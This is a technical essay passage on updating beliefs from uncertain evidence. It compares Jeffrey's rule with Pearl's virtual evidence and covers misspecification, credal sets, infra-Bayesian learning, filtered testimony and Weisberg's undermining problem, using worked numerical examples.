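Jeffrey's rule gives 12 per cent and Pearl's method gives 3 per cent. They differ because positive results are rare, at just under 6 per cent of all tests. With Pearl's method, a glimpse that favours "positive" by 4 to 1 raises the probability of a positive result from that 6 per cent to only about 20 per cent. To reach the 80 per cent that Jeffrey's rule starts from, the glimpse would have to favour "positive" by about 64 to 1.

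Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule for *correction*, where the agent adjusts to a new state of affairs that she had not expected, and Pearl's method for *improvement*, where she adds a piece of information to what she has. He admits that this is vague. A more practical test is whether the 80 per cent already takes into account how rare positive results are. If the person in the dark remembered that few results are positive and was still 80 per cent sure, Jeffrey's rule applies. If she meant only that people read results correctly four times out of five in such light, the rarity of positive results still has to be factored in, and Pearl's answer of 3 per cent is right.

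The confusion matters most when a channel has failed completely. Suppose it is pitch dark and the person reports "fifty-fifty". On Pearl's reading this is no evidence, and the probability of disease stays at 1 per cent. If a doctor enters 0.5 and 0.5 into Jeffrey's rule, it rises to about 7.7 per cent, because she has made a positive result far more probable than she thought it was before. Equal weights express ignorance under Jeffrey's rule only if the two results were equally probable beforehand. To keep her beliefs unchanged, she would have to enter the probabilities she already had, about 0.06 for a positive result and 0.94 for a negative one.

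Munk and colleagues studied the same ambiguity in continuous quantities, where the "±" sign can mean two things. A stopwatch result of "0.5 ± 0.05 seconds" may describe where the true time lies, given what the watch showed, or how far watches stray from a given true time. Jeffrey's rule applies under the first interpretation, and virtual evidence applies under the second. They designed three experiments so that the first interpretation was correct, then analysed the data as if the second were.

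The first was a calculation with normal distributions. An unknown quantity has a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a measurable quantity varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a report puts the measurable quantity at 2 ± 1. Jeffrey's rule then gives an estimate of about 1.92 for the unknown quantity, while virtual evidence gives about 1.48. The second estimate is lower because virtual evidence treats the 2 as a rough reading and averages it with the prior mean of 1, although the report's author had already concluded where the measurable quantity probably lies. With a vaguer prior (mean 0, standard deviation 5) and a report of 2 ± 0.5, the estimates are 1.98 and 1.96, so the choice of method hardly matters.

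In the second experiment, a student drops a ball from one metre and times its fall to estimate the acceleration due to gravity. The stopwatch shows 0.43 seconds, where a perfect one would have shown about 0.45, and the student takes the reading to be accurate to within 0.03 seconds. Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence give fairly similar results, and both leave plenty of probability on the true value of 9.81 metres per second squared. A newer method, distributional evidence, treats "the measurement has this distribution" as the observation, and it rules out the true value almost completely. This method suits cases where the distribution comes from many exact measurements, but the student made only one rough measurement.

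The third used seven simulated transits of a planet across its star, modelled on Kepler-90g, with a 20-minute error on each transit time. The three methods agreed about most features of the orbit, but Jeffrey's rule gave a markedly different period. None of these experiments could show that Jeffrey's rule is right in general, because each relied on the assumption that it is. They do show that the mistake can range from negligible to serious, and that an analyst cannot tell which from the report alone.

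Munk and colleagues also found that Jeffrey's weights can contradict the agent's own model. Suppose the gardener's opinion about tonight's temperature has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and her instrument is so poor that every possible reading would leave her with a standard deviation of 5. No joint distribution over temperatures and readings can produce this, because information can't make her less certain on average, even though a particular reading might. If she enters such weights anyway, she will still get an answer, with no sign of the contradiction. Virtual evidence avoids this problem because she builds it by adding a variable to her existing model. Munk and colleagues advise changing the model or getting better data when the contradiction arises. They say that modeling the uncertainty of the observation in the first place, as the first view recommends, would be ideal but is rarely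 easy.

### Seventy per cent sure, forty times over

Trpin shows what can happen when an agent whose sensor is unclear but not misleading applies Jeffrey's rule repeatedly. Freya, a microbiologist, has a sample of bacteria that belongs to either strain A or strain B, and she thinks the two are equally likely. A certain characteristic is present in 75 per cent of the parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. Her sample is strain B. She inspects 40 different parts, and each time she becomes 70 per cent sure that the characteristic is present, which it always is.

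After the first look, her probability for strain A, the false hypothesis, is 0.6. It rises to 0.80 after five looks, 0.89 after ten, and 0.99 after forty.

This happens because her probability of finding the characteristic was 0.875 before the first look, halfway between 0.75 and 1. Dropping to 0.70 counts against its presence by a Bayes factor of 3 to 1, and so counts against strain B, which always has it. The same thing happens at every look, since 0.70 is below the probability of the characteristic under either strain. Even if she starts out 99 per cent sure of strain B, two looks bring her down to 53 per cent.

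More confidence helps only gradually. If she is always 90 per cent sure that the characteristic is present, her probability for the true strain settles at 0.6, whatever it was at the start. It passes one half only if her steady confidence is above 87.5 per cent, and approaches 1 only if she is certain every time. Under Jeffrey's rule, the rate at which she expects to find the characteristic moves towards her stated confidence that she has found it, so she ends up favouring the strain whose expected rate is closest to that confidence.

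The microbiologist can also become sure of the wrong strain when her confidence varies. Trpin gives her five strains to choose from, with the characteristic present in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of parts, and the sample belongs to the 100 per cent strain. When her confidence alternates between 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.75, she is 99 per cent sure of the 75 per cent strain after 250 looks. In 1,000 simulations where her confidence varied at random between 0.7 and 0.8, she needed about 6,850 looks on average to become equally sure. An error that slow would rarely matter to a microbiologist, but it could matter to an automatic system that takes thousands of readings a day.

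One can reply that Freya's evidence was misleading. She expected the characteristic with probability 0.875, so if it is present, an experience that lowers this to 0.70 moves her away from the truth. Trpin answers that her looks were not misleading in a more objective sense, since she was always more confident of the truth than of its opposite, and that Jeffrey's rule gives too much weight to her subjective certainty. But a look that leaves her at 0.70 can be evidence for or against the characteristic, depending on her probability before the look, and Trpin's definition of misleading evidence ignores that earlier probability.

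Trpin also considers a remedy close to Field's and Pearl's. Suppose one person is 99.9 per cent sure that a die has six red faces, and another is 99.9 per cent sure that it has six blue ones. Both see a murky photograph of a throw, in which red and blue look equally likely. If each then sets the probabilities of red and blue to 0.5, both end up undecided about the die, although the photograph gave them no information. It seems more sensible that two people who have the same blurred experience need not end up with the same probabilities.

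Freya gets a very different result once she makes this allowance. Suppose "70 per cent sure" describes the strength of each look, with likelihoods of 0.7 if the characteristic is present and 0.3 if it is absent, and suppose the looks err independently. The first look then raises her probability that the characteristic is present from 0.875 to about 0.94. The probability of such a look is 0.7 under strain B and 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 under strain A, so each look favours B, the true strain, by 7 to 6. After forty of them the odds are about 476 to 1, and she is 99.8 per cent sure of strain B. This is consistent with Jeffrey's rule, which would have given the same result if she had entered 0.94 in the first place. Her mistake was to enter 0.70 every time, as if it were already her updated probability that the characteristic was present.

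Trpin has some sympathy with this kind of answer but worries that it makes the rule too flexible. If an agent may decline to update whenever the result seems wrong, no result can ever count against the rule. She also shouldn't let her prior alone decide which looks to take seriously, because if she were 99 per cent sure of the wrong die, she could dismiss every look that might have corrected her.

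## Third view: allow for faults the agent has not thought of

Freya's forty looks led her to the true strain because their errors were independent, as her likelihoods assumed. The gardener who is certain that her thermometer is sound makes the same assumption. Suppose it is stuck at high. Each high reading multiplies her odds that the greenhouse is too hot by 19, so ten of them turn even odds into 19¹⁰ to 1, about six trillion to one, though the seedlings may be freezing. She conditionalized correctly, and virtual evidence would not have helped, because she would have entered the same 19 to 1 for each reading.

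Statisticians call such a failure of realizability *misspecification*. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the agent's probability concentrates on a set of hypotheses he called the *asymptotic carrier*. This set contains only the truth when the model is correct, but it may contain several hypotheses when the model is incorrect, and the agent's probabilities for them may never converge.

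Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show for very large models that the probability concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a reading's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over the readings that actually occur. The gardener's stuck thermometer always reads high, so the divergence is ln(1/0.95), about 0.05, for "too hot" and ln(1/0.05), about 3, for "not too hot". Whatever the real temperature, the gardener becomes certain that it is too hot, because that hypothesis fits the readings less badly.

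If the broken thermometer reads high or low at random, the two divergences are equal. Her odds are then 19 to the power of the number of highs minus the number of lows. After 100 readings there is a 92 per cent chance that the two counts differ by at least two, so that her odds are at least 361 to 1 for one answer or the other. The difference keeps returning to zero as she takes more readings, so she will keep changing her mind for ever, while being nearly certain most of the time.

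A wrong model can also do little harm. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) considers an agent who believes that a coin has a fixed bias and thinks all biases equally likely. The agent's probability for heads on the next flip is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the flips strictly alternate, this settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast the model allows. But if the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, then at the end of each long run the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not come up at all in the next run. Each run of mistakes lasts twice as long as the last. Bervoets, Faure and Renou identify a way in which an agent in Berk's setting may benefit from departing from Bayes's rule.

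### A set of distributions in place of one

The third view assumes that the gardener does not know how her thermometer might break. She can hold a set of probability distributions, one for each kind of fault she is unwilling to rule out, without assigning probabilities to the members of the set. Uncertainty is called *Knightian* when the agent has no grounds for a probability. The set is usually a *credal set*, meaning that it includes its boundary and any weighted average of its members.

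A simple way to build one is by *contamination*. If P is the distribution of readings from a sound sensor and e is the probability of a fault, the set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − e)P + eQ

where Q can be any distribution at all. Suppose that, with probability 0.1, the gardener's thermometer has a persistent fault of unknown kind, and that otherwise it errs independently 5 per cent of the time. Because the fault persists, Q covers the whole run of readings. Let a be the probability that a faulty thermometer would produce n high readings in a hot greenhouse, and b the probability that it would do so in one that isn't too hot. With even prior odds, and a fault equally likely at either temperature:

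P(H) = (0.9 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.1a) / (0.9 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.1a + 0.9 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.1b)

She knows only that a and b lie between 0 and 1. P(H) is lowest when a = 0 and b = 1, and highest when a = 1 and b = 0.

| High readings in a row | Lowest P(H) | Highest P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 0.888 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.843 | above 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.409 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.051 | above 0.999 |

The figures are lowest for a thermometer that, when faulty, reads high only if the greenhouse is *not* too hot, and highest for one whose fault makes it always correct. A thermometer stuck at high falls in between, at 0.629 after fifty readings.

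The range becomes wider as the readings come in. A sound thermometer would hardly ever give a hundred high readings in a row, so her conclusion then depends almost entirely on the fault, about which she has assumed nothing. The range reflects what she knows more accurately than odds of six trillion to one, but it is less useful. It may still be enough for a decision. If opening the vents is worthwhile whenever the probability of excess heat is above 0.3, then after fifty readings she should open them under every distribution in the set. If the threshold is 0.6, the better action depends on the distribution, and she needs a further rule. The usual one is *maximin*, which selects the action whose worst expected result over the whole set is best.

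### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built a theory of learning on this idea, called *infra-Bayesianism*. They began publishing it in 2020, as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They start from the premise that an agent is part of the world it is trying to learn about, and that this world contains other things at least as complicated as the agent. No hypothesis the agent could compute will describe such a world exactly, but the agent may still be able to learn some *property* of it. Their example is a sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions with that property, and it leaves the remaining bits open. A gardener might adopt the hypothesis that her thermometer is accurate by day and assume nothing about what it shows at night.

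The agent then chooses as though an adversary, called Murphy, picked the worst member of the set. If the world is less harmful than this worst case, the agent does better than its guaranteed minimum.

Updating is the difficult part. If the agent conditions each distribution in the set on the new observation and then applies maximin again, it can abandon its own best plan. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, the reward is 0.5 whatever the agent says. If it lands heads, the reward is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

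When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" is at least as good in both environments. That leaves the plan for heads:

| If the coin shows heads, say | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the flip, the agent should plan to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin then shows heads, the agent can't rule out either environment, because heads was equally likely in both. Either answer could score 1 or 0, depending on the environment, so the worst case is 0 for both and the agent sees no reason to keep to its plan.

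Their solution is for the agent to remember what it stood to gain on the branch that didn't happen. That branch was worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent adds these amounts to the value of each answer now, it gets back exactly the figures in the table and says "tails". Each member of the set must therefore carry a number as well as a distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write such a member as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale factor and b the offset. It values a reward function f at

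λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

After an observation, the agent restricts μ to the histories consistent with that observation, adds the expected reward from all the other histories to b, and rescales the whole set. If the set has only one member, the result is ordinary conditionalization.

The theory's guarantees concern *regret*, the amount by which the agent falls short of some standard. In Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, each hypothesis assigns every action a set of possible distributions over observations. In every round nature may choose any distribution from that set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. For T rounds and a true hypothesis M:

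regret = T × (best worst-case reward per round under M) − (expected total reward received)

This standard is lower than the usual one, since the agent is compared only with someone who knows M and prepares for the worst that M allows. In return, realizability is a much weaker requirement. Some hypothesis must be true of the environment, but it may leave most of the environment undescribed. One of their examples is a household robot whose own movements follow fixed probabilities, while the people around it can do any of a range of things. For some classes of problem, they prove that regret grows only about as fast as √T, so the average shortfall per round over 10,000 rounds is roughly a tenth of what it is over 100.

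Those bounds ignore computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case. In this case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the agent's action to the average outcome, and an adversary may choose any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies them. The algorithm achieves regret of about √T, which is essentially the best possible. It need not discover all the equations, because not knowing about choices that the equations allow but the adversary never makes does not increase the agent's regret. The paper also shows that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them are very unlikely to exist.

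In these models, the agent calculates its reward from its action and its observation, so a corrupted channel can also corrupt the reward. If the gardener scored herself by the temperature on the display, a display stuck at 20 °C would give her an excellent score while the seedlings froze, and the regret bound would still hold. The theory protects her against unforeseen behaviour in the process that produces her readings. It can protect the seedlings too only if her observations at some point include something that depends on their condition.

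### What the caution costs

An agent that prepares for the worst may give up a great deal when the worst doesn't happen. Aryal and colleagues measured this with a program that chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, or "arms". One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, and the Bayesian agent gives it a probability. These are the results when both simply choose the arm they rate highest:

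| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each time an agent chooses the worse arm in a safe world, it adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose that arm 99 times.

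The results for risky worlds are also weaker evidence against Bayesian agents than they seem. The only Bayesian agents that did badly were those that gave a risky world a prior probability of 1 per cent when the true probability was 99 per cent. The reported regrets imply that the trap goes off about once in a hundred pulls, for an average loss of 10 a pull. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm usually gave the higher reward would therefore avoid that arm even if it put the probability of a risky world only slightly above 4 per cent, since 0.04 × 10 cancels the arm's advantage of 0.4.

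In another of their experiments, the first arm's chance of giving a reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism sets both anew at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm and would not switch even if the first did better for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this, because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive in order to lower its reward once the agent chooses it. That is reasonable if an adversary is a realistic possibility, but for most thermometers it isn't, and there the agent would give up learning for protection it doesn't need. Appel and Kosoy's theory allows for a less rigid agent. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its class must do about as well as the most favourable *true* hypothesis guarantees, so it can take advantage of a benign world if its class includes hypotheses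 that describe the benign regularities.

Somebody still has to choose the set. The table for the contaminated thermometer depended on the 0.1 and on the assumption that one fault governs the whole run. Suppose the gardener instead assumes that each reading, independently, has a 10 per cent chance of coming from an unknown process. The chance of a high reading is then at least 0.855 in a hot greenhouse and at most 0.145 otherwise, so every high reading multiplies the odds that the greenhouse is hot by at least 5.9. Ten of them give odds of at least 50 million to one, so she would again be convinced that the greenhouse is hot even if the thermometer were stuck. If e is 1, the set contains every distribution and she can learn nothing from any reading. She does not have to say exactly how the thermometer fails, but she must still judge how often it fails and whether its failures persist.

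Perhaps a single prior with a catch-all hypothesis would work as well. The gardener could give "some other fault" a probability of 0.1, but she must also decide how likely each sequence of readings is under that hypothesis. If she treats all sequences from a faulty thermometer as equally probable, ten high readings in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the catch-all, and she is 99.98 per cent sure of the heat after seeing them. If she instead reserves a tenth of the catch-all's probability for "always high", her probability of heat is about 0.89 after fifty high readings and falls towards one half as more arrive. A catch-all that favours simple patterns can therefore handle many faults that nobody has listed individually.

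Gelb answers that no such prior can cover everything, because an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. A commenter on the essay doubted that this matters for learning. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is connected. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner who may choose the network can submit one of n points with every pair connected. The first function returns n and the second returns 1, so a single query identifies the function without computing either in general. Someone replied in the same discussion that the example is valid but contrived, and that a class of hypotheses broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe could hardly be both practical to write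 down and feasible to learn. That seems right, but the gardener only needs her catch-all to come close enough to the real fault to keep her from false certainty, and whether it does depends on the fault.

The case against a single prior is stronger when the agent faces a predictor. In Gelb's example, Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob, a Bayesian who assigns "yes" a probability of 1/2 for each. Bob may bet on his answer or decline. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he expects to profit by betting. But Omega can predict both the truth and Bob's answers. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of the time Omega can choose one he gets wrong, and Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. An infra-Bayesian whose set includes every way Omega might choose would decline, because any bet has a negative expected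 value in the worst case. Gelb says that Bob can avoid the loss only by assuming an odd causal link between his answer and the truth. The example is relevant to deliberate corruption, where someone can anticipate how the agent will interpret its evidence, but much less relevant to accidental faults, such as a thermometer beside a warm battery.

### Evidence that someone has selected

An agent can also go wrong when every report it receives is accurate. Suppose a neighbour reads a sound thermometer ten times and, if any of the readings are high, tells the gardener about one of them. He would have a high reading to report with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 0.40, if the greenhouse isn't too hot, and almost certainly if it is. His report therefore multiplies the odds that it is too hot by about 2.5. If the gardener took it for a single ordinary reading, she would multiply them by 19.

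Evidence is *filtered* when somebody has selected it in this way. On the first view, she conditions on the fact that the neighbour reported a high reading, which requires knowing how he selects. If she doesn't know how many readings he took, on the third view she has a range of probabilities. The factor is 19 if he took one reading and approaches 1 if he took very many, so with even prior odds her probability of heat lies between 0.5 and 0.95.

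Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has argued that a computable Bayesian cannot handle filtered evidence properly in general, even from an honest speaker. An argument of this kind needs four assumptions about the listener:

- She can compute her probabilities to any accuracy she likes.
- She gives probability zero to every logical contradiction.
- She is certain that the speaker says only true things.
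- She gives some positive probability to hearing each sentence that is not a contradiction.

So her probability of hearing a sentence is positive exactly when the sentence is free of contradiction. She could then test any sentence by searching for a proof that it is contradictory while calculating her probability of hearing it ever more precisely, and one of the two procedures would eventually give an answer. But no algorithm can decide whether each sentence of a language as rich as ordinary predicate logic is contradictory, so no listener can satisfy all four assumptions. The problem doesn't arise for a thermometer with a few hundred possible readings. A listener of speech can escape it by giving up one of the assumptions, for instance by giving some probability to contradictions she hasn't yet discovered.

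Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness and the Impossibility of Learning from Testimony*, study a learner whose only access to the facts is testimony. She holds several hypotheses about how trustworthy her sources are. As a source adds to its testimony, she updates these hypotheses on the new testimony, then uses them to decide how far to believe the source. If one hypothesis with a prior above zero treats everything from that source as certain, then under what they call mild assumptions her trust in it approaches 1 and her trust in any rival approaches 0. They call this *interpretive blindness*, and it prevents her from learning anything for which only a rival source offers evidence.

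Suppose she starts with even odds between the hypothesis that the newspaper is wholly reliable, which gives each instalment of its story probability 1, and a more sceptical hypothesis, which gives each instalment probability 1/2. After ten instalments, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of full reliability, though she has checked none of them against the facts.

A *hierarchical* model might prevent this by giving her beliefs about what makes a source reliable, such as its consistency, its record of predictions or its agreement with others. Asher and Hunter argue that this fails when testimony is *argumentatively complete*, meaning that the source has an answer to every doubt about its credibility. Their example is a skilled climate denier who can always attack the source of a scientific argument if he can't attack the argument.

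The model makes the questionable choice to use one number for both the probability of the testimony under a hypothesis and the reliability that hypothesis assigns to it, which is why repetition counts as confirmation. A listener who used separate numbers could include the hypothesis that the newspaper would print its story whether or not it was true. Repetition would then favour neither that hypothesis nor full reliability, as with the bribed witnesses in the cab case. She would avoid the false certainty, but she may still be unable to tell which source to believe if she has only testimony.

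## Whether later doubts about the sensor can undo an update

An agent often comes to doubt a channel after using it. Suppose the gardener takes one high reading, opens the vents, and learns an hour later that the thermometer is stuck at high. If her model included that fault, she can undo the update. The reading raised her probability of "hot" from 0.5 to about 0.868, but the combinations "hot, stuck" and "not hot, stuck" still have equal weight. Learning that the thermometer is stuck leaves only those two, so her probability returns to 0.5.

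Evidence is *undermining* when it discredits the source of a belief rather than supporting the opposite. The gardener's model lets her respond to such evidence. An agent who uses Jeffrey's rule may have only a new probability for some fact about the world, and it is less clear how she could undo that change. Weisberg argued in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009) that she can't.

In his central example, an observer sees a jellybean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. Then she learns that the light in the room is tinted red, so a bean of any colour would look red. She has learned nothing about the bean itself, but her confidence should fall back to where it was before she looked.

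### Why the update sticks

Before she looks, the tint and the colour are independent for her. She may know, for instance, that somebody chose the bean by tossing a coin and the light by rolling a die. With R for "the bean is red" and T for "the light is tinted":

P(R given T) = P(R)

After the look, the tint has to count against red:

new P(R given T) < new P(R)

Jeffrey's rule cannot take her from the first line to the second if the look directly changes only her probabilities for "red" and "not red". To see why, suppose T is independent of every cell Eᵢ of the input partition, and let qᵢ be the input weights as before.

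The rule computes the new probability of "T and E₁" as a sum over the cells. Since E₁ is impossible given any other cell, only one term is left:

new P(T and E₁) = P(T given E₁) × q₁

Dividing by q₁, which is the new probability of E₁, gives the rigidity condition:

new P(T given E₁) = P(T given E₁)

The probability of T itself doesn't move either. By independence, P(T given Eᵢ) is just P(T) for every cell, and the weights add up to 1, so:

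new P(T) = the sum over i of P(T) × qᵢ = P(T)

Together, these steps give new P(T given E₁) = P(T given E₁) = P(T) = new P(T). The tint is therefore still independent of E₁ after the update, and because independence is symmetric, new P(E₁ given T) = new P(E₁). When the observer learns of the tint, she keeps the probability for red that she had after the look, whatever weights she chose.

Strict conditionalization has the same problem, and it is more severe. If she conditioned on "the bean is red", its probability is now 1, and no later conditioning can lower it.

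The proof also applies to good news about the channel. In *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, Miller (2016) mentions a drug that makes colour vision especially reliable. Someone who sees a green bicycle and later learns that she had taken this drug should become more confident that the bicycle is green, but a rigid update on "the bicycle is green" prevents this.

### Holism against commutativity

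Weisberg presents the problem as a conflict between two demands that many philosophers accept. *Confirmational holism* says that what an experience supports always depends on the agent's background assumptions. *Commutativity* says that the order in which evidence arrives should not matter if the total evidence is the same. He argues that neither strict conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule can satisfy both.

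Suppose the bean starts with a probability of 0.1 of being red, and a look by itself raises this to 0.316. The observer has two experiences, the look and the news of the tint, and these are her final probabilities for red:

| How she treats the look | Look, then tint | Tint, then look |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: takes "red" as certain unless she already knows of the tint | 1 | 0.1 |
| Strict: always takes "red" as certain | 1 | 1 |
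| Jeffrey: the weight depends on what she knows about the light | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| Jeffrey: the look has the same Bayes factor in either order | 0.316 | 0.316 |

If an observer lets her knowledge of the light affect the input, she respects holism while she is looking, but her final beliefs depend on the order. If she always gives the look the same weight, as Field proposed, she ends up with the same beliefs in both orders. But she then gives a bean's red look as much weight under a light she knows is tinted as under an ordinary lamp. No row has 0.1 in both columns, which is where a sensible observer would end up.

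### Four cells in place of two

The usual repair is to treat the bean's appearance as evidence about the light as well as about the bean's color. Suppose the observer assigns a prior of 0.1 to the bean being red and an independent prior of 0.2 to the light being tinted. The bean is certain to look red if it is red or the light is tinted. Otherwise it looks red with probability 0.05.

| Combination | Prior | Probability of looking red | Product | New probability |
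|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, tinted | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| Red, plain light | 0.08 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.253 |
| Not red, tinted | 0.18 | 1 | 0.180 | 0.570 |
| Not red, plain light | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.114 |

The products add up to 0.316, and the probability of red is 0.100/0.316, which by coincidence is also about 0.316. She can get this probability by conditioning strictly on "the bean looks red". If she can't put how it looks into words, she can use Jeffrey's rule with the four combinations as cells and the last column as weights.

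The look also raises her probability that the light is tinted from 0.2 to 0.633, because every bean looks red under a tinted light, whereas she expected only 14.5 per cent to look red under a plain one. If she now learns that the light is tinted, her probability for red falls back to 0.063/0.633, or 0.1. If she learns that it is plain, her probability for red rises to 0.69. If she instead learns of the tint before the look, her probability for red stays at 0.1, because any bean would look red. This update therefore satisfies both of Weisberg's demands as far as the light is concerned.

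A second observer moves "red" to 0.316 and "not red" to 0.684, then recomputes all her other probabilities from those two. Her probability for a tint stays at 0.2, and learning of the tint leaves red at 0.316. The two observers agree completely about the bean until they learn something about the light.

Wagner (2011) replies to Weisberg along these lines in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* He says that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails, and that on a suitable partition the rule allows exactly the revision Weisberg asks for. In the example above, the probability of a tint before the look is 0.2 whether or not the bean is red. After the look it is still 0.2 given that the bean is red, but 0.833 given that it isn't, because a bean of another colour that looks red is most likely under a red light. An update on "red" and "not red"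 has to hold both conditional probabilities fixed, so rigidity fails on that partition.

Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also attributes the problem to the choice of partition, and argues that Jeffrey's rule would be of little use if it applied only to evidence that nothing could undermine, since nearly any evidence can be undermined. Jeffrey had already recommended such finer partitions for experiences that bear on several propositions at once, so they were not invented to save the rule. For example, an agent who sees a hat that looks red and dirty would assign weights to "red and dirty", "red and clean", "dirty but not red" and "neither".

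### What the finer partition costs

The weights on the four cells contain more information than the look's effect on each proposition separately. In Miller's example, someone becomes 70 per cent sure that a ball is red and 90 per cent sure that it is spherical. The probability that it is both could be anything from 60 to 70 per cent.

This gap is more serious for the jellybean. Suppose the observer knows only that, after looking, her probabilities are 0.316 for red and 0.633 for a tint. Her probability for "red and tinted" could then be anything from 0 to 0.316. If it is 0, learning of a tint would make her certain that the bean is not red. If it is 0.316, learning of a tint would raise her probability for red to 0.5. Her probability for red after learning of a tint should be 0.1, but Jeffrey's rule does not determine this value. The table above used the likelihoods to get it.

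Miller accepts this and divides learning from experience into two steps. First the experience changes some probabilities directly, which he calls an *exogenous* revision because no rule in the Bayesian model governs it. Then the agent uses the rule to work out the *endogenous* revisions that follow. The rule preserves independence between a cell and any proposition outside the partition, but the first step can set the weights of "red and tinted" and the other combinations of colour and tint to any values that add up to 1. It can therefore make the tint relevant to the colour before the agent applies the rule. In a later paper, *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* (2019), Miller concedes that much of what is interesting about undermining happens when the agent chooses her weights, which Bayesian theory leaves open.

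So the repair shows that Jeffrey's rule is compatible with undermining, which was the point in dispute, but the likelihoods determine the result. If a faint tint would make only 60 per cent of non-red beans look red, seeing a bean that looks red would raise the probability that it is red to about 0.41, and learning of the tint would lower it to about 0.16 instead of 0.1. The observer has to know how strong the tint would be to know how far to lower the probability.

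She must also have thought of the tint before she looked, or be able to go back and add it to her model. Each further fault she allows for, such as coloured glasses or a dyed sugar coating, doubles the number of cells. Ten possible faults and the bean's colour give 2,048 cells, though she needs far fewer numbers if she knows how the faults combine.

*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) suggests a more modest way to use the rule. It says that Weisberg's argument assumes the observer updates *all* her probabilities from the single partition of "red" and "not red", which she need not do. Suppose that, whatever the light, 90 per cent of red beans taste of cherry and no other beans do. Given the bean's colour, its look doesn't affect the chance that it tastes of cherry, so she can safely use the coarse partition for the flavour, and gets 0.9 × 0.316, or about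 0.28. She shouldn't use it for the tint, because rigidity fails there.

Such targeted updates require less of her when she looks, but they leave her without joint probabilities for the bean and the light. When she later learns about the light, she still has to work out how this bears on the colour, and her earlier updates won't help. The paper concedes that Weisberg's other complaints, about the order of evidence and where the inputs come from, remain. It says they become more pressing once one recognises how much background information matters.

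### What she knows about her own experience

*For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* (Huber 2014) uses a sock instead of the jellybean. Sophia initially gives probability 0.1 to the sock's being red and thinks the lighting is irrelevant to its colour. She looks at the sock and moves to 0.9 by Jeffrey's rule on "red" and "not red", then becomes certain that the lighting makes all socks look red. Given these assumptions, she cannot return to 0.1. Weisberg concludes that something is wrong with the rule, while Huber concludes that the assumptions give Sophia no reason to return to 0.1.

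Huber's argument depends on taking the input literally. If the experience changed *only* Sophia's probabilities for "red" and "not red", then she has formed no belief about what changed them. For all she knows, she heard about the sock from a friend, had a vision, or suffered a lapse of rationality, so it would be odd if news about the lighting made her less confident. The lighting seems obviously relevant to readers because they know that she used her eyes. If Sophia had even a slight hunch that she had used her eyes, Huber says, the experience would have affected further propositions, and they would belong in the partition.

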